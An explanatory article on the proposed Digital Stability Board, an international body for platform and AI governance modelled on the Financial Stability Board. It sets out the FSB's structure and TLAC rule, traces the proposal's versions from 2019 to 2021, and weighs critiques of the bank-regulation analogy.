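# The Digital Stability Board: a proposal to govern digital platforms and AI on the model of the Financial Stability Board

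## What the Financial Stability Board is and how it works

The Digital Stability Board (DSB) is a proposed international body that would coordinate standards and policy for digital platforms, data and artificial intelligence (AI). Robert Fay proposed it in an essay in *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank he joined after several senior posts at the Bank of Canada. In *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, Fay and Medhora (2021) were still urging the G20, the forum of major economies, to create the board, but it has never been created.

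The proposed Digital Stability Board is named after and modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which deals with systemic risk in finance. This is the risk that one failure spreads through connections and damages the whole system. A bank that collapses in one country owes money to banks in others, and its troubles can frighten investors everywhere. National authorities watch their own banks and markets, but it is harder for any one of them to see the links between countries. The FSB brings these authorities together with the organisations that write international financial rules, so that they look for the same weaknesses and adopt compatible remedies. It has fewer than 40 staff and no power to give orders.

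### From Forum to Board

The FSB grew out of a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of rich industrial democracies, set up the Forum in 1999 to exchange information and cooperate in supervising financial markets. Fay and Medhora (then CIGI's president) describe it as essentially a "talk shop". Few countries belonged to it, and nothing compelled them to act on its recommendations.

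In response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Forum decided in March 2009 to admit the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission. On 2 April, the G20 leaders, meeting in London, backed its relaunch as the FSB with a broader mandate. According to a press release the same day (FSB, 2009), a Plenary of members would take the decisions, and a Steering Committee would guide the work between Plenary meetings. A full-time Secretary General and a larger secretariat would support them from Basel, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

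Countries that joined also committed to keeping their financial sectors open and transparent, implementing international financial standards, and undergoing periodic peer reviews. In these reviews, other members examine whether a country has carried out the standards it agreed to.

At its first meeting, in Basel in June 2009, the FSB set up three standing committees (FSB 2009), one for each stage of its work, and all three still exist. In September the G20 leaders endorsed its founding Charter at their Pittsburgh summit (FSB 2009). They endorsed an amended version, the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (FSB 2012), at Los Cabos three years later, and in January 2013 the FSB became an association under Swiss law.

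None of these steps gave the FSB legal authority over its members. It differed from the Forum in its wider membership, its mandate from heads of government who expected progress reports, and its members' promise to let one another inspect their work.

### Members, outreach and staff

The FSB has 70 member institutions, according to its annual financial report of September 2026 (FSB, 2026). Its membership covers 25 jurisdictions (24 countries and territories plus the European Union) and 10 international organisations and standard-setting bodies, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes capital rules for banks. Russia is still listed as a member, but its authorities have agreed not to attend meetings at present.

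Large economies get more seats than small ones. The United States sends its Treasury, central bank and securities regulator, while Singapore sends only its monetary authority. The Charter also fixes the rank of attendees: central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies, deputy finance ministers, or in some cases their immediate deputies. The people who agree to a standard in the Plenary can therefore often put it into effect at home. They decide by consensus, without voting. In the year to March 2026 the Plenary met four times, twice online.

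About 70 jurisdictions outside the FSB take part through six Regional Consultative Groups. In these groups, their authorities discuss vulnerabilities and FSB plans with members. The FSB encourages them to adopt the same reforms, but they have no seat in the Plenary.

The secretariat had a headcount of 37.6 on 31 March 2026. Its costs for the year were 15.2 million Swiss francs, of which the BIS paid 14.9 million. The BIS also provided free offices. The Chair, Andrew Bailey, is Governor of the Bank of England and receives no pay from the FSB. An organisation this small cannot study the world's financial system alone, so it relies heavily on its members for analysis and monitoring.

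### The three stages

The FSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a cycle in which the board assesses vulnerabilities, develops policy and monitors implementation, with a standing committee in charge of each stage.

Vulnerabilities assessment is a regular search for weaknesses that could spread harm across the whole financial system. The responsible committee, led by Bank of Canada Governor Tiff Macklem, looks for problems such as excessive borrowing, investments that many institutions hold at once, and funds that let investors withdraw quickly while holding assets that take time to sell. It focuses on cross-border weaknesses. It also contributes, with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to an Early Warning Exercise on extreme but plausible scenarios. When the committee thinks a weakness needs action, it takes a proposal to the Plenary.

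At the June 2026 Plenary meeting, for example, members discussed high asset prices, government debt, the rapid growth of private credit, possible outages at critical points in the financial system, and the cyber risks of new AI models (FSB, 2026). They were particularly worried that several shocks might set off several of these weaknesses at once.

The Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation, chaired by Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve, is responsible for developing policy. Much of the expertise is in the standard-setting bodies: the Basel Committee for banks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions for securities markets, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for insurers. These bodies report to the FSB on their work but remain independent. The FSB tries to coordinate their projects and looks for gaps between them. If a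 problem affects several sectors or falls outside every other body's field, the Charter allows the FSB to develop a standard itself, in collaboration with the other bodies. The FSB is supposed to consult the public on policy proposals, and the Plenary then adopts the final text.

The Plenary adopts soft law, meaning agreed rules that are not legally binding and take effect when states or firms adopt them. A central bank or parliament still has to turn these rules into binding requirements for banks.

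That is why the FSB puts so much work into monitoring implementation. The Standing Committee on Standards Implementation, under Ryozo Himino of the Bank of Japan, tracks how members implement the standards they have agreed. It monitors a few priority areas most closely, including bank capital, derivatives markets and the handling of failing banks, and the FSB publishes a table of each jurisdiction's progress in these areas.

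The committee also runs the peer reviews. Some examine a single country. The FSB published reviews of Spain and the Netherlands in November 2025 and planned reviews of China and Türkiye for 2026. Other reviews examine one subject across many countries, such as the FSB's 2025 review of crypto-asset regulation in 37 jurisdictions, some of them outside its membership. If the monitoring reveals a widespread problem, the committee refers it back to the people who assess vulnerabilities and write policy, and they may revise the standard.

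### What the FSB cannot do

The FSB is not based on a treaty, and its Charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations" (Article 23). The articles of association that the FSB (2013) adopted as a Swiss association apply the same principle to its policy decisions and let members withdraw from any activity or decision that conflicts with their own legal or policy frameworks. A government that ignores an FSB standard breaks a political commitment, but the FSB cannot take it to court.

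The FSB does not supervise firms either. National and European authorities license banks, inspect their books and fine them. The FSB helps supervisors of the same firm work together. For instance, it sets guidelines for supervisory colleges, in which the authorities that oversee different parts of an international bank share information. Under its standards, the authorities of a big bank's home country and of the main countries where it operates should also maintain a Crisis Management Group to plan for the bank's failure (FSB, 2026). These authorities have to act if the bank fails.

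The FSB itself can apply only softer pressure. It can publish a member's progress, subject the member to peer review, and report to the G20.

### One rule from start to finish: loss-absorbing capacity

A rule for the world's largest banks shows how the FSB's parts work together. Regulators call these banks global systemically important banks because the failure of any one could do serious damage well beyond its home country. During the crisis, governments faced a bad choice between letting such a bank collapse and rescuing it with public money.

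The alternative is an orderly "resolution". Public authorities take charge of the failing bank, make its investors bear the losses and keep its essential services running. One of their main tools is the "bail-in", in which they write down the bank's debts or convert them into shares, so that creditors pay for rebuilding it. But a bail-in works only if the bank already has enough of the right kind of debt and capital.

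At their 2009 Pittsburgh summit, the G20 leaders asked for tools to deal with failing financial groups. In response, the FSB set up a specialist committee, the Resolution Steering Group, in 2010. A general standard for resolution followed in 2011. In a September 2013 report, the FSB concluded that the largest banks must have enough loss-absorbing capacity for an orderly resolution. The G20 leaders, at their St Petersburg summit, asked the FSB for proposals by the end of 2014. The FSB's consultation paper *Adequacy of loss absorbing capacity of global systemically important banks in resolution* (2014) responded with a set of principles and a detailed draft of the rule.

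The FSB wrote this standard itself, in consultation with the Basel Committee. The draft drew 62 comment letters, and most respondents supported its aim, according to the FSB's *Overview of the post-consultation revisions to the TLAC Principles and Term Sheet* (2015). The Basel Committee studied the effect on banks, and a BIS-chaired expert group estimated the effect on the economy. The FSB changed parts of the draft in response to the letters and studies.

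On 9 November 2015 the FSB (2015) issued the final standard on Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity, or TLAC. It contains two minimums, and a bank has to meet both:

| Minimum TLAC | From 1 January 2019 | From 1 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk-weighted assets | 16% | 18% |
| Share of the leverage ratio denominator | 6% | 6.75% |

Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. The leverage ratio denominator measures a bank's total exposures without adjusting for risk, so the bank cannot shrink its requirement by classing its assets as safe.

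For a hypothetical bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $2,500 billion of total exposures, the minimum based on risk-weighted assets is $180 billion from 2022, and the minimum based on total exposures is about $169 billion. The bank must meet the higher of the two, so it needs at least $180 billion of capital and debt that can absorb losses if it fails. If its exposures were $3,000 billion, the second minimum would rise to $202.5 billion, and the bank would need at least that much.

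Banks headquartered in emerging economies got more time, until 2025 to meet the lower pair of minimums and until 2028 to meet the higher pair. The deadlines would come sooner if corporate debt markets in these economies reached 55% of GDP within five years, since a bank needs buyers for the debt it has to issue.

Before the rule took effect, the impact studies estimated that it would raise the average borrower's interest rate by 2.2 to 3.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and lower annual output by 2 to 2.8 basis points of GDP in the long run. They also estimated that it would bring a benefit of at least 15 to 20 basis points of GDP a year by making crises rarer and less costly.

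At that point the standard did not yet bind any banks, because each jurisdiction first had to write it into its own rules. The US Federal Reserve did so by regulation in December 2016, and the European Union did so in 2019 by amending its Capital Requirements Regulation.

National and European authorities make sure that each bank they are responsible for meets the requirement. The Crisis Management Groups assess more broadly whether authorities could carry out a resolution in practice, and the FSB collects their findings every year. Its *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) covers 29 global banks.

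The FSB itself checks jurisdictions' progress on TLAC rules. Its progress table groups them by whether they have a final rule in force, a draft or a final rule not yet in effect, or no draft. Another category covers jurisdictions where the minimum does not apply because they are home neither to one of these banks nor to a subsidiary that authorities would resolve separately.

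## What the Digital Stability Board would do and who would run it

The name was in use five months before Fay's essay. On 27 May 2019 Jim Balsillie, the chair of CIGI and a former co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry phone, spoke in Ottawa to the International Grand Committee. The committee was a group of parliamentarians from several countries who had been meeting since November 2018 to examine large technology companies. Balsillie cited the FSB as a precedent and told them that the world needed "a digital stability board".

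He wanted the countries in the room to found it, and others could join over time. He counted 14 countries, nine members of the committee and five guests, but that was probably too high. Bob Zimmer, the Canadian MP in the chair, had named 12 earlier that evening, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2019). The official report on the hearings, the House of Commons of Canada's *International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy* (2019), put the number at 11.

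More seriously, parliamentarians cannot by themselves commit their governments to an international body. The declaration the delegates signed the next day did not mention a new board. They promised to foster competition, make platforms more accountable, protect privacy and strengthen democracy, and they agreed to go on meeting. Balsillie put the new institution last of six recommendations in his formal testimony that morning, which openparliament.ca reproduces. The other five were measures a single country could take, such as banning personalised online advertising in elections and protecting whistle-blowers. Balsillie (2024) still recommended a Digital Stability Board in slides for the United Nations.

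### Fay's 2019 essay

Balsillie had discussed the board for a couple of minutes. Fay gave it a structure in an essay that CIGI published on 29 October 2019. Balsillie chaired CIGI, where Fay worked, and it is unclear which of them thought of the idea first. The Grand Committee was about to hold its next meeting in Dublin, and that week Fay published a shorter version of the essay in The Irish Times, *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*. He called the committee a "natural springboard" for the board because its members were large and small countries with different cultures and institutions. The board's mandate would come from "global leaders", whom he did not name.

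In Fay's design, a Plenary of officials from the founding countries would set the board's objectives and oversee its work. Standard-setting bodies, which have seats in the FSB's Plenary, would instead take part through working groups, together with regulators, policy makers, civil society and the platforms. These groups would have clear mandates and report to the Plenary. Companies such as Google and Facebook would therefore help prepare proposals about their own industry, while governments would presumably keep the final decision.

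Fay gave the board four objectives:

- coordinate standards, regulations and policies across all the areas that platforms touch
- follow developments, advise on best practice and consider what regulators should do about vulnerabilities
- assess the vulnerabilities that arise from these technologies, including their effects on civil society
- pass the results to other organisations, above all the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules Fay thought out of date for big data and AI

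The second and third overlap a good deal. Fay did not give the new board the job of checking whether members had carried out the standards they agreed to, though earlier in the same essay he described this as the last stage of the FSB's process. In this version, "monitor" meant watching what happened in technology.

AI was one part of the board's very wide remit. Under the first objective, Fay listed privacy, ethics, data quality, the right to move data between services, and algorithmic accountability. He grouped these as governance of the "data and AI value chain", the path from collecting data to using it in an algorithm. He also included social media content, competition policy and the integrity of elections. The board would write global principles and standards for all of these areas and leave countries room to vary them according to national values.

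Fay wanted the board to build on existing work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had just issued AI principles, the European Union had its data protection law, and engineering and standards organisations were working on the ethics of autonomous systems, but nobody was coordinating these efforts. One of the board's first steps would be to list such initiatives and note where they agreed, diverged or left gaps. Eventually it would write a universal declaration on AI ethics, modelled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Fay proposed no text or timetable for it.

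He did not want to hand the work to an existing organisation. The IMF and the World Bank, he argued, were already busy and lacked expertise in many of these subjects, so reform under them would probably stay piecemeal. Member countries would pay for the new board, which would also accept voluntary donations and contributions in kind from working group participants.

### From parliamentarians to the G20

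A year later, the proposal still relied on the Grand Committee for political support. Fay (2020), in *The role of international policymaking and cooperation*, presented the board to a meeting of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and noted that parliamentarians from 19 countries had attended the committee's sessions. He listed the United States among these countries, but not China.

For this audience he put more weight on countries with little say in digital rules. He divided the digital world into three "data realms". In the American realm, companies mostly set their own terms. The EU regulates companies and protects individual rights, and China keeps its data at home and builds national champions. He estimated that roughly 2 billion people lived in these realms and close to 6 billion outside them. He gave the board the new task of making sure that developing countries and civil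 society had a voice, partly through an outreach programme.

The G20 had little to do with the plan at this stage. In 2019 Fay mentioned that Japan's G20 presidency had taken up "data free flow with trust" as a theme, which he took as a sign that the time was right. An undated article published during the pandemic by ORF, an Indian think tank, suggested that India use its coming G20 presidency to lead discussions on digital governance. But neither text included a call for the G20 to create the board.

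Fay and Medhora made that request in September 2021, in their brief for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. They now called the G20 the "obvious body" to set up the board because it had done the same for finance, had experience setting a new organisation's priorities, and had already endorsed cooperation on trustworthy AI. They left out the Grand Committee.

The chain of command became firmer with the new sponsor. The working groups would report to the Plenary and ultimately to the G20. The Plenary would meet once a year, perhaps more often at first, and decide which concrete outcomes the board must achieve. That is infrequent for a board with such a broad remit, and the FSB's Plenary meets more often.

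The first objective was still coordination, but it now explicitly included disinformation. The second, heavily revised, was to monitor whether principles, standards and policies were being put into effect, which made the board much more like the FSB. Some of this monitoring could feed into existing work, such as the OECD's peer reviews and the country assessments of the IMF and the World Bank.

Fay and Medhora also wanted peer reviews of how well the social media platforms themselves followed the rules. This goes beyond the FSB, which does not review individual banks. The term "peer review" fits platforms less well than it fits countries reviewing each other, because a platform's peers are its competitors. Fay and Medhora did not explain who would do the reviewing.

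Their third objective, assessing vulnerabilities, came with a demand Fay had not made in 2019, that assessors have access to the platforms' data and algorithms. The two authors expected the platforms to fight this, but argued that regulators of banks and medicines already get comparable access. They left open whether the board's own staff would see the material or only national regulators, who could then pass on their findings.

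The fourth objective was to try out new ways of governing. Financial regulators use "sandboxes", in which a firm tests a new product under supervision, usually on a small scale. Fay and Medhora suggested testing rules in sandboxes too, so that a regulator could see what a new requirement does before imposing it on everyone. Finally, the board would pass its work on to other organisations and spread good practice, especially to countries with few experts of their own. Its main publication would be an annual report on digital opportunities and risks, similar to those of the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements.

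Fay returned to the subject in a chapter called "A Model for Global Governance of Platforms", in Moore and Tambini's *Regulating Big Tech* (2022). The 2021 brief cites the chapter, then forthcoming, for the principle that global rules should leave room for national values and cultures.

### Why standards came first

In 2021, Fay and Medhora proposed that the board start by coordinating technical standards instead of compiling the inventory, because standards can fill the gap until legislation catches up, and lawmakers often build them into regulations later.

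They drew here on Michel Girard, a CIGI fellow who had spent nine years at the Standards Council of Canada. Girard had endorsed the Digital Stability Board in a 2019 essay that CIGI published alongside Fay's. He cited a survey that found more than 200 organisations writing standards for digital industries, many of them industry consortia or open-source projects. He argued that these groups are good at making products work together but are not set up to ask the public whether a product should exist or what it might do to people. The WTO has principles for writing international standards, including openness, consensus and real opportunities for developing countries to take part. No organisation had a mandate from governments to hold all the digital standard setters to these principles or to coordinate their work, and Girard thought the new board could do both.

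The following year, Girard (2020) proposed a separate body in *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation*, modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The task force's interoperability standards would let organisations combine data from different sources, for example by describing sensor readings in the same way. Its governance standards would cover questions such as who owns data and how to treat personal information. Traditional standards bodies usually take two to three years to write a standard and review it every five years. Girard wanted the task force to work much faster and to update some standards continuously.

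He no longer thought the United Nations could host this work, partly because of the rivalry between the United States and China. He proposed starting with countries with similar values and creating a "single data zone" in which data could move freely between them. The brief presents Fay's board as one of several related proposals. Another, from Patrick Leblond and Susan Ariel Aaronson, was an International Data Standards Board for Canada, the EU, the United States and Japan. It would have regularly assessed whether its members complied.

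Fay and Medhora adopted Girard's argument and put the task force inside their own board, as a Digital Standards Working Group. It would set harmonised technical and governance standards for the whole chain from data to platform, including standards on bias, explainability and safety in algorithms. In 2019 Fay had mainly wanted the board to coordinate other people's work and fill gaps. Setting standards gave it a second role, and the working group could compete with the organisations the board was supposed to coordinate.

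The table compares Fay's essay, his UNCTAD statement and the brief for the T20.

| | October 2019 | October 2020 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Grand Committee as springboard, open to others | Grand Committee as political base | G20 |
| Mandate | From "global leaders" | Source not stated | From the G20, with reports back to it |
| Scope | Data and AI, social media content, competition, elections | The data value chain | As in 2019, with disinformation named |
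| Functions | Coordinate, follow developments, assess vulnerabilities, inform other bodies | Coordinate, follow developments and vulnerabilities, inform other bodies, include developing countries | Coordinate, monitor implementation, assess vulnerabilities, test new rules, inform other bodies |
| First task | Inventory of existing initiatives | Not stated | Coordination of standard setting |

### An illustration: algorithmic accountability

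Algorithmic accountability means that those who run an automated system must explain how it works and answer for its effects. An obvious candidate is the software that decides which posts people see on social media. According to the House of Commons of Canada, Heidi Tworek of the University of British Columbia told the Grand Committee in 2019 that only 29% of Americans or Britons understood that an algorithm organised their Facebook feed. Taylor Owen, who edited the 2019 collection for CIGI, listed algorithmic accountability among the issues that need international collaboration, partly so that countries apply and enforce the same rules.

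None of these authors followed an issue through the board from start to finish. The case below is hypothetical and uses the 2021 design.

Suppose researchers in several countries suspect a platform's ranking software of spreading false claims about voting much further than corrections. A working group on vulnerabilities would investigate. It would need data on what the software had promoted, and enough information about the ranking rules to tell whether the rules were the cause or users were simply sharing the false claims more. If the platform refused to share this, the board could not force it to, because nobody has proposed giving the board legal powers. A national regulator would have to demand the information, so the group would depend on countries whose laws allowed this.

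If the suspicion proved right, the board would check which existing rules applied. It might find many general principles about transparent AI but no rule specifying what platforms must test. The Plenary could then ask the Digital Standards Working Group to write a standard. A draft might require large platforms to record what their ranking software is designed to maximise, test major changes for certain harms before release, and show regulators the results. The platforms' engineers would be useful in this group because they know which tests are feasible, but they would also have an interest in easy tests. The regulators and civil society groups involved would need enough expertise to notice if the proposed tests were too easy.

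Two or three countries could try the draft in a sandbox for a year. If they found that tests designed in English miss the same problem in Spanish or Malay, the working group would revise the text before the Plenary adopted it.

The standard would still be soft law, so each country could adapt it to its values. One might apply it to all political content and another only to false information about when and where to vote. But too much variation would defeat the purpose, which Girard summed up in the slogan "one standard, one test", because a platform would again face a different test in every country.

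The board would then monitor progress. It could use OECD reviews to see which countries had adopted the standard and its own reviews to see whether platforms were following it. The findings would go to the G20 and perhaps into the annual report. If platforms passed the tests but false claims still spread as widely as before, the working groups would have to reconsider the standard.

### What the proposals leave open

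None of the proposals includes a voting rule, so the illustration leaves out how the Plenary would adopt anything. If the board decided by consensus, as the FSB does, the United States, China and the EU could each block a standard, and Fay's own account of the three data realms suggests they would often disagree. Majority voting would avoid this deadlock, but outvoted governments could decline to apply the result.

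The proposals also differ on who should belong. Balsillie spoke of "like-minded nations", and Girard wanted partners with similar values for his task force. Fay wrote in 2019 that the reform process should be open to all countries and organisations that wished to join. Fay and Medhora did not say whether the board's membership would match the G20's or extend beyond it. The G20 includes China and Russia, so it is not a like-minded group.

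It is also unclear whom a country would send to the board. Digital policy has no obvious counterpart to the central bankers and finance officials who attend the FSB. Fay told the UNCTAD meeting that governments divide decisions among ministries for health, finance, labour and so on, while digital technologies affect the work of all of them. A privacy commissioner could not make commitments for a competition authority, and in many countries neither has power over elections.

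None of the versions specifies a budget, staff size or headquarters. Fay and Medhora named no host that would support the digital board as the Bank for International Settlements supports the FSB. Fay listed funding sources in his 2019 essay but set no limits on who could donate. Platforms would sit on the working groups, so they could also contribute staff time to drafting standards for their own products.

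Fay and Medhora said least about the consequences of non-compliance. A country that ignored a standard might get a poor review and some embarrassment at the G20, much as it would under the FSB. For platforms, they proposed a review but no penalty, so a company that failed would face only the sanctions that national regulators could already impose.

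## Whether the comparison with bank regulation holds

Fay's case for the Digital Stability Board is an argument from precedent. CIGI put it most simply in slides for UNCTAD: "If we can regulate global banks, we can regulate global tech firms." The longer version, in Fay's 2019 essay *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework* and the 2021 brief, has five premises, although Fay never listed them:

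1. Platforms resemble banks before 2008, in that a few global, opaque, interconnected and lightly regulated companies dominate.
2. The FSB delivered real reform in finance.
3. It did so because of the way it is organised.
4. The same kind of organisation would work for digital technology.
5. Existing international bodies cannot do the job.

### Are platforms like banks before 2008?

Fay recalls that banks grew very large under light regulation in the 1990s and 2000s, and that policy makers trusted self-interest and reputation to keep them in check. He sees the same mistake with platforms. He also argues that 5G, digital identities and the Internet of Things carry systemic risk because they connect so much. He claims that misuse of platforms' data could do far more damage than the financial crisis, but gives no estimate to support this.

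In *Platform Responsibility Reforms*, which is about harmful content, Lupo-Pasini compares banks and platforms in more detail and finds much in common. He discusses the FSB but not the proposed board, so applying his argument to the board goes beyond what he wrote. He points out that both banks and platforms depend on networks and can harm other people. A bank profits from risky investments, but its creditors, and eventually the whole financial system, may bear the losses. A platform profits from attracting users, and strict policing of content would slow its growth, so it has a reason to tolerate some harmful posts.

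Harm spreads differently among platforms than among banks, though. One bank's failure can cause others to fail. A false claim can also spread from one platform to another, but it does not bankrupt them. If a large social network collapsed, its rivals would probably gain users.

Fay's point about systemic risk applies better to cyberattacks and outages, where many organisations depend on the same service, than to privacy, competition and the integrity of elections. These are serious problems, but they mostly do not involve one failure setting off another. A regular search for vulnerabilities on the FSB's model would therefore suit some parts of the board's remit much better than others.

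"Lightly regulated" also described platforms better in 2019 than it does now. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets regulators require the largest platforms to hand over data and explain their algorithms. But that is the law of one jurisdiction, and Fay's complaint was that companies operate globally under rules that apply only within borders.

### What the FSB has achieved

In 2010, CIGI published a collection of essays on whether the FSB could be an effective "fourth pillar" of global economic governance, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO. In 2019, Fay called the progress of financial reform "proof" that the FSB's processes work.

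The Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) gives a more mixed picture. South Africa's G20 presidency had asked for the review because of concerns that governments were losing their commitment to the reforms. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led it with a small group of Plenary members. Their interim report covers the main reforms since the crisis:

| Reform | Position in October 2025 |
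|---|---|
| First Basel III bank standards (2010) | Widely adopted, in many cases well after the deadline |
| Final Basel III standards (2017, due January 2023) | Still incomplete in several countries, including the UK, which planned to finish in 2027, and the US, which had no new date |
| Rules for derivatives traded outside exchanges | Largely complete, with gaps mainly in small markets |
| Measures for banks that are "too big to fail" | Loss-absorbing capacity rules in place for the largest banks, but gaps in funding for resolution, legal powers and preparations for bail-ins |
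| Rules for investment funds and other non-banks | Uneven, with gaps for money market funds and open-ended funds |

The reviewers estimated that Basel III would take nearly 20 years from the start of work to full implementation. They saw this as a risk in itself, because finance keeps changing before the rules take full effect. Such a timetable would be hard to defend for digital technology, which changes at least as fast.

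Some evidence suggests that the reforms helped. A 2021 FSB evaluation found that the too-big-to-fail reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, though gaps remained. According to the 2025 review, the Basel rules already in force helped prevent a worse banking crisis in 2023. In both cases, however, the FSB was assessing a programme it had helped to run.

Quarles suggested a tougher test based on how often governments have to rescue markets. They had to do so in March 2020, when investment funds and other non-banks came under severe strain. Crediting the FSB with all of this is also generous, because the Basel Committee wrote Basel III and the FSB mainly coordinated and reported on progress.

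Lupo-Pasini is less impressed by the derivatives reforms than the FSB is. He argues that countries are still far from having common rules, and that they manage the differences by recognising each other's rules or applying their own abroad. Both assessments could be right, because countries can carry out the agreed reforms through different rules. But a digital board would promise companies and users consistent standards, so for this comparison the similarity of countries' rules matters more than whether they have adopted the reforms.

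The FSB's record therefore supports a modest version of Fay's claim. A body without legal powers can help bring about large reforms, especially for banks, but those reforms may take decades and leave important gaps.

### Was it the institution or the crisis?

Fay and Medhora attribute the FSB's success to its structure and to forums that bring together policy makers, regulators, standard setters and civil society. The 2025 review points to another explanation. Governments have generally implemented the recommendations agreed soon after the crisis more fully than later ones. The reviewers thought the memory of the crisis might have spurred governments on at first, and the pandemic might have distracted them later.

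The FSB's basic structure was much the same in both periods, so structure alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because governments have had less time for the later reforms, and some of those may be harder. Still, it suggests the FSB works best when governments already want to act.

The most successful agreement in bank regulation is also much older than the FSB. Lupo-Pasini recounts that in the 1980s, American and British regulators required banks to fund at least 3 to 5% of their assets with capital. Japanese banks faced looser rules, which let them raise money more cheaply and win a substantial share of the US market within a few years.

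The Americans and British could either lower their standards or persuade Japan to raise its own. They negotiated in the Basel Committee, where regulators had been working together since 1974, and the United States threatened to suspend Japanese banks' licences. Japan gave way, and the regulators agreed the first Basel Accord in 1988.

This story partly supports Fay. Regulators who already knew each other found it easier to agree, and would have noticed if one of them held out. Later, the IMF and the World Bank checked whether countries complied, and investors expected banks to meet the standard. But the threat to shut Japanese banks out of the US market was at least as important, and no committee structure can create such a threat.

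In their 2021 brief, Fay and Medhora criticise the Financial Stability Forum because it could not compel countries to act, yet the FSB cannot compel them either. They acknowledge that the FSB is not based on a treaty, and treat its success without one as a strength.

They may have meant the political pressure of progress reports to the G20 and of peer reviews, which the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes as "an obligation of membership". But a government can choose to tolerate a bad review. In the 2025 report, Quarles described a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation" and recommended looking for ways to strengthen the monitoring. The Bank of Japan (2026) announced the publication of a further report from the review in October 2026.

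Fay's 2019 version of the digital board would have been closer to the Financial Stability Forum, because it did not include checks on implementation. The 2021 version adds these checks, but it would still need governments to care about the results.

### What finance had that digital technology lacks

At least four conditions helped the FSB and the Basel Committee. The table compares them with conditions for social media content and advanced AI. Here, "advanced AI" means the most capable models and the severe accidents or misuse they might make possible.

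| Finance | Social media content | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments all wanted to avoid banking crises | Governments disagree about what is harmful | Governments want to avoid catastrophes, but also compete for the lead |
| National supervisors could inspect banks' books | Some regulators can demand data, many cannot | Legal powers are new and uneven |
| Public regulators wrote standards and applied them at home | Companies write many of the rules themselves | Standards are young, with no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio |
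| The 2008 crisis forced governments to act | There have been many scandals but no comparable shock | There has been no comparable catastrophe |

Access to company data is a particular problem for the 2021 design, in which the board would organise reviews of the platforms themselves. National authorities can examine a bank because it needs a licence, which they can withdraw. A platform can often enter a country without a licence, just by letting people there use it.

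Fay and Medhora's comparison with the access that bank regulators get is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such access is impossible or outrageous. But bank supervisors had these powers long before the FSB existed, and the FSB could build on them. Many members of a digital board would first have to pass laws to create them. The FSB's record is also little evidence of whether an international body can review companies well, because the FSB reviews only jurisdictions.

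Regulators would need experts as well as data. Drezner notes in *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham* that large platforms pay far better than governments, which leaves legislators and regulators at a disadvantage. However, Haggart (2019) points out in *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem* that finance is at least as complex and global as the platforms, and people do not usually conclude that states cannot regulate it.

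Digital technology has experienced standard setters, such as the International Organization for Standardization and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Unlike these bodies, the Basel Committee is made up of public authorities that can apply its standards in their own countries. Industry consortia created about 60% of standards and specifications in information and communications technology, according to figures Girard cites. Consortia have no authority to decide how much privacy a user should give up.

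Drezner accepts that a crisis such as a massive scandal could in theory open the way to regulation, but adds that Facebook has had many scandals without much change in how governments regulate content. Fay and Medhora hoped the pandemic would provide the impetus for a Digital Stability Board, as the Second World War did for the IMF and the World Bank, but the G20 did not take up the idea.

### Social media content: the hardest case

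Drezner's main argument is that global rules work when the great powers agree on them, and that international organisations matter much less. He counts as a great power any jurisdiction with a market large enough to make rules that others have to follow. If the great powers agree but smaller countries resist, a club such as the G20 can set the standard and push the others to comply. If the great powers disagree, they may sign a token agreement that nobody enforces, which Drezner calls "sham governance".

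Governments often gain from having the same rules, even if each would prefer its own, but sometimes the change costs more than the common rule is worth. Drezner's example is electrical sockets. A single type would save travellers from buying adapters, but no country will replace its sockets for that reason.

Drezner thinks agreement on content is similarly out of reach. The US Constitution protects many kinds of speech that other countries restrict, and US law gives platforms unusually broad immunity for what their users post. China's definition of harmful content includes "smearing national heroes and martyrs". India also restricts some speech on religious and national grounds. He expects no substantive global governance of content for a generation.

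He does not mention the Digital Stability Board or the FSB, but his theory implies that the FSB could succeed because the large economies agreed on the need for safer banks. It also implies that a digital board with the same committees would fail on content, because those economies disagree about it.

Fay replies that his design leaves room for national variation. CERRE's *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems*, by Lamy and Liebhaberg, also calls for the G20 to create the board. It similarly recommends convergence as far as possible and organised "co-existence" where differences are legitimate and unavoidable.

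For example, countries could agree on how platforms report the posts they remove without agreeing on which posts platforms should remove. Regulators could then compare platforms across borders. Drezner's objection would apply fully only if the board tried to write common rules on speech.

But variation can weaken regulation, as it did in banking. Lupo-Pasini recommends starting with flexible standards, citing the first Basel Accord, which was only about 30 pages long and which regulators could adapt to their own systems. They made later versions stricter and more detailed. He also acknowledges that the early versions gave banks too much freedom in calculating their risks. Banks used that freedom to get around the capital requirement and borrow more, which contributed to the 2008 crisis. A digital board could make the same mistake if it adopted loose rules to win wide agreement.

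Haggart objects to global rules for a different reason. Adapting a trilemma from the economist Dani Rodrik, he argues that democracy, national sovereignty and global platform governance cannot all fully coexist. If one set of rules applies everywhere, national voters cannot change it. A world democracy could give them a say, but no global political community exists to support one. That leaves democratic countries to make their own rules and accept less uniformity.

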